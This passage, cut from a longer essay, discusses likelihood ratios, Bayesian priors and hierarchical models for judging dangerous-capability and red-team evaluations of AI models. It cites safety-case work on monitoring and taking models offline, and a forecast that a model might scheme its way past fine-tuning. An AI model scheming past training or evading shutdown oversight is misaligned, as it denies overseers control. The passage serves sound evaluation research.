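The main attraction of the likelihood ratio is that people who disagree about a model can agree about the ratio. One reviewer may think a new model is almost certainly dangerous and another that it is almost certainly harmless, but both can calculate that 30 failures are 17 times as probable at a 1% success rate as at 10%. The calculation needs no prior between the hypotheses, which is why Royall considered the ratio an objective measure of evidence. The ratio can also be used unchanged in a Bayesian analysis, where it is the factor by which the data change the relative probability of the two hypotheses.

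Likelihoodists also object to frequentists' use of results that did not occur. The p-value for three successes against "1% or less" includes the probability of every higher number of successes up to 30, although the model succeeded only three times. A likelihoodist sees no reason why the probability of 17 successes should affect how we interpret three.

Data can also be very improbable under a hypothesis and still support it over another. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze, 2022) gives the example of two people who both carry a gene variant found in one person in 10,000. The probability that both carry it is about 1 in 20,000 if they are siblings and 1 in 100 million if they are unrelated, so the shared variant favours the sibling hypothesis by 5,000 to 1. Someone who considered only the first probability would wrongly count the variant as evidence against their being siblings.

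This argument is effective against Fisher's p-value when nobody specifies an alternative, but less effective against Neyman and Pearson, who name an alternative and choose their tests by comparing how probable the data are under both hypotheses.

### Benchmarks and misleading evidence

Royall proposed a scale for judging likelihood ratios such as 17 to 1. He imagined two urns, one containing only white balls and the other containing half white and half black. Someone draws balls from one of the urns, returning each ball before drawing the next. Each white ball is twice as probable from the all-white urn, so three in a row give a ratio of 2³ = 8 and five give 2⁵ = 32. Royall called a ratio of 8 fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 strong evidence. A reader can interpret a likelihood ratio by asking how many white balls in a row would be equally convincing. The ratio of 17 from thirty failures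 on the hazardous task is equivalent to just over four white balls in a row.

By these benchmarks, 22 failures in a row would be fairly strong evidence for 1% over 10%, and 37 would be strong evidence. Two successes in 30 support 10% over 1% by a ratio of 6.9, which falls short of both benchmarks, although a frequentist test on the same data would reject "1% or less" at the 5% level. The cut-offs are conventions, as Tokhadze stresses, and a ratio of 8 is as arbitrary a threshold as a p-value of 0.05.

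Hacking came to doubt that a likelihood ratio means the same thing in every setting. In a 1972 review of Edwards's book, he imagined capturing an enemy tank with the serial number 2176, when the numbers are known to start at 1. The best-supported total is exactly 2,176 tanks, because any larger total makes that number less probable. The likelihood ratio favoring this total over 3,000 is 3,000/2,176, or about 1.4 to 1. A measurement with normally distributed errors could give the same ratio for two possible lengths, but Hacking had "no inclination" to say that the support was equally strong in both cases. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, agrees that raw ratios are not comparable across applications but argues that statisticians could calibrate them. The doubt matters less for evaluators who compare the same two success rates every time than for those who want to compare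 an 8-to-1 result on a hacking task with an 8-to-1 result from a biology trial with a different design.

Strong evidence can also point the wrong way. A model with a 10% success rate will sometimes fail 30 times in a row, and the ratio will then favour 1% by 17 to 1. Likelihoodists can show that this sort of thing is rare. Suppose that the reassuring hypothesis H₀ is true, and let S be the set of results that favour the worrying hypothesis H₁ by a factor of c or more. For every result x in S, P(x | H₀) is at most P(x | H₁)/c. Adding up over all the results in S gives

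P(S | H₀) ≤ P(S | H₁)/c ≤ 1/c,

because P(S | H₁) cannot exceed 1. The same proof works with the hypotheses exchanged. Misleading evidence of strength 8 therefore has a probability of at most 12.5%, and misleading evidence of strength 32 has a probability of at most 3.1%.

The true figures are often much lower. In the 30-attempt example, a model with a 1% success rate produces a ratio of 8 or more only if it succeeds at least three times, which happens in 0.3% of evaluations. A model with a 10% success rate produces a ratio of 1/8 or less only if it never succeeds, which happens in 4.2%. Inconclusive evidence, with a ratio between 1/8 and 8, is more common. It occurs when the model succeeds once or twice, which happens in 26% of evaluations at a 1% success rate and 37% at a 10% success rate.

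These percentages are frequentist error probabilities. Royall accepted them for planning an evaluation, such as deciding how many attempts to run, but not for interpreting its result. Once the model has failed 30 times, he would report only the ratio of 17 to 1.

### What a clean result is worth when harm is rare

Kaur applies likelihood ratios to red-team tests, in which evaluators send a model many hostile prompts and count the harmful answers. The worrying hypothesis is some rate of harmful answers, and the reassuring one is usually half that rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If none of n prompts produces a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

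[(1 − worrying rate)/(1 − reassuring rate)]ⁿ.

For small rates, this is close to e⁻ᵈ, where d is the difference between the expected numbers of harmful answers under the two hypotheses. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public set AdvBench, a 1% rate would produce 5.2 harmful answers on average and a 0.5% rate would produce 2.6. The difference is 2.6, so a clean result favors the lower rate by about 14 to 1. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the expected numbers are 0.52 and 0.26, and the ratio is 0.77, or 1.3 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. As harm gets rarer, both expected numbers approach zero, so a clean result becomes likely under both hypotheses and the ratio approaches 1.

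The number of clean prompts needed for a given ratio therefore grows about tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer:

| Worrying rate (the reassuring rate is half) | Clean prompts for a factor of 2 | Clean prompts for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examines has 2,100 prompts. That is plenty if the worrying rate is 1%, but at 0.1% it is enough only for a factor of 2. With at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot reach a factor of 2 if the worrying rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

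Choosing a more extreme reassuring hypothesis helps only a little. If the alternative to a 1% rate is that the model never gives a harmful answer, a factor of 10 still takes 230 clean prompts, about half of the 458. Null results are weak because the harm is rare even under the worrying hypothesis.

Unlike a clean result, a single harmful answer can favour either rate. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 0.1%, one harmful answer favours the worrying rate by a ratio of 1.54, which makes it stronger evidence than a clean result. When the worrying rate is 1%, one harmful answer favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, only half the weight of a clean result, because a model at 1% would probably have given several. Kaur calculates that a clean result and one harmful answer carry equal weight when the worrying rate is about 0.133%. At that point, each changes the ratio by a factor of about 1.4,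 in opposite directions. This crossing point is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so it falls to about 0.0007% for a test of 100,000.

In this comparison, one harmful answer favours the worrying rate by at most 2 to 1, however rare the harm, because that rate is only twice the other. The ratio concerns how often the model gives such answers, not whether it can give them at all, which is why it may seem too small when the model has just explained how to make a nerve agent.

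Kaur's sample sizes also assume that the prompts are independent, but test sets often contain families of similar prompts. If the prompts come in groups of ten and the correlation within a group is 0.1, then 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. For the 1% rate, this reduces the likelihood ratio from a clean result from about 14 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

### A rival made to fit

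A hypothesis tailored to the exact sequence of results, like the one built around successes on attempts 4, 11 and 27, poses a problem for the law of likelihood. The results favor it over the 10% hypothesis by about 17,000 to 1, while they favor the 10% hypothesis over the 1% hypothesis by only 76 to 1. George Barnard, a leading advocate of likelihood methods, recognized that there is always a rival hypothesis on which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

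Royall accepted the consequence. In his version, someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. This result is 52 times as probable if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds as it is if the pack is normal, and any other card would have favored a matching trick pack just as strongly. Royall replied that people who find this disturbing are confusing evidence with belief. They are right to keep believing that the pack is normal, because such trick packs are very rare, but the card is still evidence for the trick pack over the normal one.

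Mayo finds the appeal to belief inadequate. Suppose one evaluator predicts before the test that a model will succeed only when it has a particular software tool, and another proposes the same hypothesis after noticing that all three successful runs had the tool. The hypothesis may be equally plausible in both cases, so prior belief cannot account for any difference between them. Mayo holds that there is a difference, because only the prediction could have failed. She adds that explanations invented afterwards are often very convincing, so the judgment of the person who invented them is a poor safeguard.

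Lew has a better reply than Royall's for the case of a tailored sequence. Edwards limited the law to comparisons within a statistical model, and the binomial model assumes that the success rate is the same on every attempt. A hypothesis that the rate is 100% on attempts 4, 11 and 27 and zero on the others is outside that model. The law therefore doesn't apply to a comparison between that hypothesis and the 10% hypothesis, so the case isn't an objection to the law.

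Two calculations support Lew's distinction. First, the ratio between 10% and 1% is 76 whether evaluators record the full sequence or only the number of successes, because the number of possible orders cancels out. The tailored hypothesis's advantage over the 10% hypothesis does depend on what they record. If they record only the number, the tailored hypothesis becomes that the model was bound to succeed three times, and its advantage is about 4 to 1 instead of 17,000 to 1. Second, searching for the best-fitting rate does limited damage within the binomial model. If the true rate is 1%, the best-fitting rate after 30 attempts beats it by 8 to 1 or more only when there are at least two successes, which happens in 3.6% of evaluations. Among tailored sequences, there are about a billion possible rivals, and one of them always fits perfectly. The proof that misleading evidence is rare applies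 to each rival on its own, so it doesn't cover a rival chosen from a billion after seeing the data.

But this restriction has a drawback. Suppose the three successes came on attempts 28, 29 and 30, just after an engineer had repaired a faulty tool. The hypothesis that the success rate changed at attempt 28 also lies outside the binomial model, but evaluators should take it seriously. They would need a wider model before they could use the law to compare this hypothesis with a constant success rate, and a likelihood ratio between 10% and 1% does not show that they need one. Mayo makes the related objection that checking whether a single model is adequate is not a comparison between two hypotheses, so a strict likelihoodist must either skip the check or use another school's methods.

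The objection is therefore serious for anyone who uses the data to choose the hypotheses and then reports the likelihood ratio as though they had been chosen beforehand. It matters little for an evaluator who specifies the two rates in advance and has reason to treat the attempts as alike.

### From evidence to belief and action

Royall's answer to the card example relies on separating evidence from belief, and the philosopher Greg Gandenberger thinks this separation makes the likelihood approach useless on its own. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, he argues that likelihoodist assessments of evidence can't guide beliefs or actions well without prior probabilities. In an earlier paper, *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (2014), he offers a proof that no rule based purely on likelihoods meets minimal requirements for deciding which hypotheses to commit to.

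Tokhadze reconstructs the argument with a machine that draws tickets from an urn. A likelihoodist who wants to guide belief might propose that above some ratio, perhaps a high one, everyone should believe the better-supported hypothesis over its rival. Suppose the urn holds ten tickets and the machine draws numbers 0, 4, 6 and 8. It may be choosing at random, with a 50% chance for each ticket, or following a fixed rule that produces the same set every time. The probability of this set is 1 in 1,024 if the machine chooses at random, and 1 if it always draws exactly these tickets. The ratio is 1,024 to 1 in favour of the rule, but nobody should conclude from one draw that the machine is following it, since every possible set would have favoured some rule just as strongly. Raising the threshold does not help, because an urn with more tickets would produce a larger ratio.

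Tokhadze replies that the threshold can vary with the context. In this example it could lie between 1,024 and about a million, so that one draw would not establish a fixed rule but a second, identical draw would. This avoids the paradox, but someone still has to choose the threshold. By Bayes' theorem, if one hypothesis starts out k times less probable than another, the likelihood ratio in its favor must exceed k to make it the more probable of the two. Choosing the right threshold for each context therefore amounts to choosing a prior.

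Tokhadze's more constructive suggestion is that people can compare two hypotheses without knowing how probable each one is. They need only a rough idea of the ratio between the priors, which they may be able to judge from factors like how simple the hypotheses are and how well they have predicted earlier findings. Suppose a reviewer has no idea how probable it is that the model's success rate is exactly 10%, but thinks 10% is at most three times as plausible as 1%. Thirty failures favour 1% by 17 to 1, so after seeing them this reviewer should find 1% more plausible. A reviewer who began by thinking 10% fifty times as plausible should still favour 10%, but only by about 3 to 1.

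This improves on having to supply a full prior, and it shows how a published ratio can be useful to readers who disagree. It does not refute Gandenberger, because the ratio between the priors is itself prior information, and Tokhadze grants that in many cases nobody can estimate it without subjective judgment. The conclusion is also only comparative. If the model's true success rate is 4%, both hypotheses are false, but the evaluation will still often strongly favour one of them.

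Another reply to Gandenberger is that likelihoodists don't have to provide guidance. The philosopher Elliott Sober advises people who cannot defend their priors with evidence to "change the subject" from what to believe to what the evidence favours. Scientists can often do that and wait for more data, but a regulator who has to approve or refuse a release makes a decision even by waiting, because waiting delays the model. The regulator can't choose on the basis of a ratio of 17 to 1 alone, because the choice also requires some view of how probable the worrying success rate is and how much harm each mistake would cause.

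## The Bayesian view: evidence changes how probable the capability is

With a prior, the regulator can turn a likelihood ratio into the probability that a model has the worrying success rate. Bayesians are willing to supply a prior because they use probability to measure how confident someone should be in a claim, as well as how often an event happens. In this sense a model can have a 10% probability of being dangerous, even though it either is dangerous or isn't.

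Write H₁ for the worrying hypothesis, H₀ for the reassuring one and E for the test result. The probability that H₁ is true and E occurs is P(H₁ | E) × P(E), and it is also P(E | H₁) × P(H₁), so these two products are equal. The same holds for H₀. Dividing the equation for H₁ by the one for H₀ cancels P(E) and gives Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(H₁ | E)/P(H₀ | E) = [P(E | H₁)/P(E | H₀)] × [P(H₁)/P(H₀)].

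The odds after the test are the likelihood ratio times the odds before it. Suppose the model's success rate on the hazardous task must be either 10% or 1%, and an evaluator gives each a prior of 50%, so the prior odds are 1. Thirty failures have a likelihood ratio of 0.057, so the posterior odds are 0.057, and the probability of the 10% rate is 0.057/1.057, or about 5%. An evaluator who starts at 90% for the 10% rate has prior odds of 9 and posterior odds of 0.52, which is a probability of 34%.

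| Prior for the 10% rate | After 0 successes in 30 | After 1 success | After 3 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 44% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 89% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 39% | 98.7% |
| 90% | 34% | 85% | 99.9% |

Three successes favour the 10% rate by 76 to 1, but someone who began by giving that rate a 1% probability should still think the lower rate slightly more probable. Evaluators can also apply the rule in stages. After 15 failures the evaluator who began at 90% is at 68%, and using 68% as the prior for the next 15 gives the same 34% as updating on all 30 at once.

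The case for the Bayesian view is strongest when someone has to make a decision. The table's probabilities after 30 failures, for priors of 10% and 90%, match the shares of cleared models that were dangerous in the earlier example of 1,000 tested models. A regulator who knew how common dangerous models were would be foolish to ignore it, and Bayes' rule is just the arithmetic for taking it into account. Nobody knows that proportion for a new kind of model, but Bayesians argue that the regulator still needs to know how probable it is that the model is dangerous. Releasing the model makes sense only if the danger is improbable enough, so someone who releases it without naming a prior is still relying on one.

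*LearnLM* (2024), a Google report on adapting its Gemini models for teaching, gives a practical reason for using Bayesian statistics, describing them as "directly quantifying the probability of hypotheses". Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about safety thresholds in *HiBayES*. If a developer sets an alarm at 25% correct answers, a score of 25.1% should worry the developer only slightly more than 24.9%. A posterior gives the probability that the true rate is above the threshold, and this probability hardly differs between the two scores.

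### Estimating the rate itself

A real model could have any success rate from 0 to 1, not just one of two, so Bayesians usually spread the prior over the whole range. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying it by the likelihood of k successes and n − k failures gives another beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with a mean of (a + k)/(a + b + n).

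The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all success rates as equally probable. With this prior, 30 failures in 30 attempts give a posterior mean of 1/32, or 3.1%, and a 3.8% probability that the rate is above 10%. Three successes in 30 attempts give a mean of 12.5% and a 62% probability that the rate is above 10%.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose reporting posterior means and intervals of this kind instead of pass@k, a common score that estimates the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. Their formulas also cover graded answers, such as partly correct ones. They tested 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts per problem, and counted the attempts needed for the model ranking to settle into its final order. On one set, the ranking settled after about 44 attempts on average with the posterior mean and about 70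 with the best version of pass@k. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On a third, the ranking often failed to settle within 80 attempts under any method.

The faster convergence comes from dropping pass@k, not from the prior. Hariri and colleagues prove that with a uniform prior the posterior mean ranks models in exactly the same order as the plain average, because it is the average moved slightly towards 50%. The comparison also favours the average somewhat, since the final order was the order of the averages after 80 attempts. The Bayesian method adds an estimate of uncertainty that is valid for small samples. In a simulation with known success rates, it showed that 80 attempts at each of 30 questions were too few to separate a model at 60.8% from one at 62.1%. Separating them with about 95% confidence took 199 attempts per question.

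Evaluators who worry about repeated attacks can use the posterior to calculate the chance of at least one success. With a uniform prior, the chance that ten further tries include a success after 30 failures is 10/41, or 24%. This figure is lower than the frequentist upper bound of 63% because it averages over all the success rates the model might have.

### Where a prior over capability can come from

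A uniform prior ignores what evaluators knew before the test, which is often a good deal, most obviously from earlier models. Hariri and colleagues simulated eight models and slightly altered "updates" of each, then ranked the updates using the original models' results as the prior. This prior improved the ranking when there were few new attempts. When it included as many as 16 old attempts per question, it helped at first but made the ranking worse than a uniform prior did after more new attempts.

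Those updates were small, but real ones may be large. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy network, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs. Suppose AISI had recorded 30 failures by Sol (an invented number) and counted them as Astra's. With a uniform prior, Astra's 11 successes would have raised the posterior mean to only 12/43, or 28%, even though Astra itself had not failed in any completed run. If each of Sol's failures counted as a tenth of an attempt, the posterior mean would be 75%. The right discount depends on how much the new model differs from the old one, which is what the test was meant to measure.

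Related benchmarks can supply a prior if models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. Luettgau and colleagues suggest studying such links, for instance whether a model's score on college computer science questions predicts its success at hacking challenges. But in their data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 84% of questions correctly on two reasoning benchmarks and 47% on two coding benchmarks, so a confident prior based on its reasoning scores would have been far too high for coding.

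Evaluators can also forecast the next model's score by plotting the scores of past models against release date or training compute and extending the trend. But steady progress in one quantity can produce a jump in another. The attack in "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. If the steps are independent, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step completes the whole attack 3% of the time, while a model with a 98% chance completes it 52% of the time. A forecaster who extrapolated the success rate per step might predict the second model's result well, but one who extrapolated from completed attacks would have seen almost none and would probably expect few more.

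Expert forecasts can include knowledge that is in no dataset, such as a change in how a developer trains its models. But experts have seen the same past models as everyone else, so a break in the trend may surprise all of them. This is a particular concern when copies of one language model replace the experts, a cheaper method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the panel's answers and revise. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 resolved forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The panel then estimated the probability of various weaknesses in a safety argument, for example 73% that attackers'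 own datasets would undermine the evaluation and 19% that a model would scheme its way past fine-tuning. These estimates were reproducible, changing by only a few percentage points over ten repetitions, but the copies share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

A partial safeguard against all these failures is to keep some probability on the possibility that past evidence is uninformative about the new model. In the Zero Energy example, suppose AISI had given 90% weight to the prior based on Sol's failures and 10% to a uniform prior. Eleven straight successes are so improbable under the prior based on Sol that nearly all the weight moves to the uniform prior, and the posterior mean becomes 92%. Evidence can never raise a prior probability of exactly zero, because zero odds stay zero whatever the likelihood ratio.

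### Borrowing information across tasks: HiBayES

HiBayES, the method that Luettgau and colleagues developed at AISI, lets the data determine how much one set of results should influence the estimate for another. It is a hierarchical model, meaning that it represents evaluation data in layers, with attempts inside tasks and tasks inside domains such as coding or reasoning. In the simplest example, for one model and several domains, the analysis runs as follows:

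1. Treat the number of correct answers in each domain as binomial, with a separate success rate for each domain.
2. Convert each rate to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and a rate of 10% becomes about −2.2.
3. Assume that the domains' log-odds come from one normal distribution, whose mean and spread are unknown.
4. Choose priors for that mean and spread.
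5. Calculate the posterior for all the unknowns together. This has no simple formula, so the software draws thousands of samples from it and checks that four separate runs agree.
6. Report the mean for each domain and the narrowest interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

Step 3 produces partial pooling, a compromise between estimating each domain separately, which would waste information when domains are alike, and combining them all, which would hide real differences. The hierarchical model moves each domain's estimate towards the common mean, and moves it further if the domain has few data points or the domains resemble one another.

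The layers also change the overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives an average of about 78%, which mostly reflects the reasoning questions because there were more of them. HiBayES put the overall rate midway between the rates for the two domains.

The most relevant example for dangerous capabilities is GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that require a model to work as an agent. Luettgau and colleagues gave four AI models about ten attempts per task under each setting and found that, on most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every one. An ordinary binomial model handles such results badly because it treats ten failures at one task as nearly as informative as one failure at each of ten tasks. They replaced it with a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a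 beta distribution that all the tasks share. The beta-binomial model scored better on a standard measure of how well a statistical model predicts new data. Using it, they also found that more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty but did not clearly help o1 on the hardest tasks.

Anyone applying HiBayES to a rare capability would have to change its priors. For the overall mean in log-odds, the published examples use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That is a mild assumption for a school-style benchmark with thousands of questions, but it would be a strong one for our hazardous task, because it gives a success rate below 1% a probability of less than 1 in 100,000. After 30 failures in 30 attempts, the posterior mean would be about 8% and the probability that the rate is above 10% would be about 30%, compared with 3.1% and 3.8% under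 the uniform prior. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before looking at the data, which would reveal the problem. Under this prior, only about 0.2% of simulated 30-attempt evaluations would give a null result, a figure few people would accept for a difficult attack.

Their rule for declaring two models equal is also risky in small samples. If one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's, they take this as evidence that the models perform equally well. Two models that each fail all five attempts have identical intervals, from 0% to 39% with a uniform prior, but one could easily be several times as capable as the other.

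Frequentist methods can also account for these layers. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate computers, which resamples scenarios, then settings within each scenario, then runs. It needs no prior, but it cannot help with a null result, because resampling only failures always yields failures. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares HiBayES with a similar bootstrap and finds that HiBayES's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Hierarchical models can also correct for families of similar prompts, the problem that weakened Kaur's clean results. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by similarity within a Bayesian model and report that this reduced the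 average error of their performance estimates by 4% to 73%.

### How far the evidence moved the probability

A high posterior does not show that the test was informative, because the prior may have been high already. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) illustrates this with a program that judges whether a system has passed its tests. The program worked well on the previous version of the system, so most people would think it probably reliable. But if the requirements have changed and nobody knows how the program handles the new ones, it might have performed just as well on the old version whether or not it is reliable now. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that its past performance therefore gives no support to the claim that it is reliable.

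Philosophers have proposed many measures of how much evidence E confirms a claim C. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, compare several, including these four, where ¬C means that C is false:

- Good's weight of evidence, which grew out of wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing: log[P(E | C)/P(E | ¬C)]
- Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure: [P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)]/[P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C)]
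- Keynes's measure: log[P(C | E)/P(C)]
- Eells's measure: P(C | E) − P(C)

All four are positive if the evidence supports the claim and negative if it counts against it. Let C be the claim that the success rate is 10%, with 1% as the only alternative. Three successes in 30 then give these values, using logarithms to base 10:

| Measure | Prior 1% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
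| Kemeny and Oppenheim | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Keynes | 1.64 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Eells | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and Kemeny and Oppenheim's is the same ratio rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so neither depends on the prior for C, unlike the other two measures. Eells's measure stays small for someone who was already 90% sure of C, however strong the evidence is, because no result could raise the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Bloomfield and Rushby note that all four can be written in terms of the prior and posterior of C alone. Written this way, Good's measure is the logarithm of the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, and it still doesn't depend on the prior because changing the prior multiplies both odds by the same factor. This independence is guaranteed only when C and its rival are point hypotheses, because with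 a range of rates someone must decide how to average the likelihoods.

Good's measure is therefore the natural one to publish for readers who disagree. Eells's measure suits a developer asking whether a test changed its mind enough to be worth the cost. Neither measure replaces the posterior probability, but people easily confuse support with probability. Bloomfield and Rushby cite experiments in which people were told about a disease that affects 1% of the population and a test that catches every case but also gives 10% of healthy people a positive result. On average, people put the probability of disease after a positive test at 85%, when it is about 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that they were reporting how strongly the test supported the diagnosis.

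### How sure each part of a safety case must be

Barrett and colleagues tried to apply these methods to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. They used a hypothetical case for the claim that an AI model cannot add to the risk of cyberattacks. They described the Keynes and Eells measures as ways to weigh each piece of evidence, but computed neither. Experts would have to supply the probabilities, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how to obtain them or how much weight is enough.

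They did calculate how doubts accumulate. One fragment of the case claims that if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appeared, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. This rests on three narrower claims, about monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. Each has evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant, and one more assumption joins the three claims, which makes seven components. If the components are independent, the probability that all hold is the product of their probabilities. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower limit on that probability even when the components are not independent.

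With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three claims, and some doubt about the assumptions, the product was about 20% and the cautious limit was zero. For the whole fragment to reach 95%, each of its seven components needs a probability of about 99.3% by either method, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A full safety case has many more components, and 95% might not be enough for a severe harm.

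Capability tests can reach that level more easily than some other components. If the only possible success rates are 1% and 10%, with a prior of 50% each, 52 failures in a row make the lower rate 99.3% probable. But a developer can't run 52 trials of whether its executives would shut down a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues expected judgments about the future to be especially hard to make with such confidence. They add that each part might need less confidence under a different structure, such as several independent arguments for the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since proposed a method that treats components differently depending on how independent and diverse they are.

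### When a developer and its critics start from different priors

A developer benefits from a low prior for danger, and its critics may suspect that it chose one for that reason. Suppose the developer starts at 1% and a critic at 90%. After 30 failures they are at 0.06% and 34%, and they cannot use Bayes' rule to determine who is right. Many safety engineers distrust such numbers altogether. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews about confidence in safety cases in which 13 of 19 practitioners took a negative view of quantitative methods and only one took a positive view.

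Bayesians usually answer with a sensitivity analysis: they repeat the calculation with different priors and report which conclusions stay the same. Suppose a regulator will clear a model only if the probability of the 10% rate is below 5%. After 30 failures, anyone whose prior for the 10% rate was below 48% should agree to clear it. After 60 failures the limit rises to 94%, so even the critic should agree. The same approach works for a whole safety case. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) varies the confidence in one assumption from full belief to full disbelief and traces the effect on the top-level claim.

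More data will bring the developer and the critic closer together only if they agree on the likelihoods. If the critic thinks the evaluators used poor prompts, further failures with the same prompts will not settle the argument. Data may also be too scarce for priors to stop mattering. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) finds that a few responses per prompt can be enough without making the result more sensitive to the prior, but it studied benchmarks with many prompts. With only 30 attempts at a single task, the result can still depend on the prior, as the HiBayES example showed.

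Luettgau and colleagues also reply that other methods involve the same judgment without it being stated. They argue that a stated prior is open to criticism, whereas maximum likelihood, which estimates the success rate as the value that makes the data most probable, amounts to assuming that all values are equally plausible. This is true in that the maximum likelihood estimate is also the most probable value under a uniform prior. But it overstates the case against frequentists, whose error rates hold for every possible success rate and so require no assumption about which are plausible.

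The reply works better against decisions than against estimates. A regulator that clears every model after 30 failures applies the same standard to a small model with no history of hacking and to the successor of a model that nearly succeeded. By the 5% criterion, this is reasonable only if the prior for the 10% rate is below 48% in both cases. The regulator may well hold such priors, but critics cannot see or dispute them if the rule specifies only the number of failures.

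## Can a likelihood ratio be reported without a prior over capability?

A likelihood ratio between two specific success rates needs no prior. The claims "the model has the capability" and "the model lacks it" each allow many success rates, and the data have a different probability under each rate. To get a single ratio between these claims, an evaluator must either assign a weight to each rate or follow a rule that replaces the weights. Neither approach requires the evaluator to say how probable it was, before the test, that the model had the capability.

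Statisticians often use "prior" for two different things, which makes the question look harder than it is. The prior between hypotheses is how probable each hypothesis was before the test. The weighting within a hypothesis is how probable each success rate would be if that hypothesis were true. Someone might doubt that a model can carry out a certain attack (the prior between hypotheses) but expect that a model able to do it would succeed about 20% of the time (the weighting within a hypothesis).

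*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) points out that the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure for comparing hypotheses, requires a weighting within each hypothesis but no prior between them. Only the weighting can therefore affect the ratio. With two point hypotheses, there is nothing to weight. In that case, according to *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* (2023), the likelihood ratio is a Bayes factor that stays the same whatever the prior.

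### Evidence as a rule for updating

Halpern and Pucella (2003), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, show how evidence can be strong when nobody has a prior. Alice picks either a fair coin or a double-headed one and tosses it 100 times, getting heads every time. Bob knows nothing about how she picked the coin, so he cannot calculate the probability that it is double-headed. If she had only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of picking the double-headed coin, he should still believe that the coin is fair. But he can say that the result is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable with the double-headed coin as with the fair one. Halpern and Pucella treat evidence as a function that turns any prior into a posterior, so Bob can report the function and let other people put in their own priors.

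Halpern and Pucella give each hypothesis a weight, which is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses. If the only possible success rates are 1% and 10%, no successes in 30 attempts gives the 10% rate a weight of 0.042/(0.740 + 0.042), or 5.4%. The weights add up to 1, but Halpern and Pucella advise against treating them as probabilities. To get probabilities, a reader still has to combine the weights with a prior, as in Bayes' rule.

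Their method requires each hypothesis to assign a single probability to every observation. To weigh a set of hypotheses, they add up the weights of its members, so the answer depends on which hypotheses are listed. If an evaluator lists 11% as another worrying rate, the combined weight of the worrying rates rises from 5.4% to 9%, even though the model has made no further attempts. Adding up the weights is equivalent to assuming beforehand that every listed rate is equally probable.

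### From one rate to a range of rates

Many likelihoodists refuse to assign a likelihood to a hypothesis such as "10% or more". It is in effect a long list of point hypotheses joined by "or", and its likelihood depends on how probable each of them is if one of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that likelihoodists consider judgments about those probabilities too subjective to be part of a measure of evidence. According to Chalom and Prado (2015), in *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm*, Edwards dismissed composite hypotheses as "uninteresting to science" and Royall considered it an advantage of his approach that it left them out. This is a problem for evaluators, who are seldom concerned with only one rate.

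Bayesians accept the judgment and average the likelihood over the range. If w₁(p) is the weighting within the worrying hypothesis, the probability of the data under that hypothesis is

P(E | H₁) = ∫ P(E | p) w₁(p) dp,

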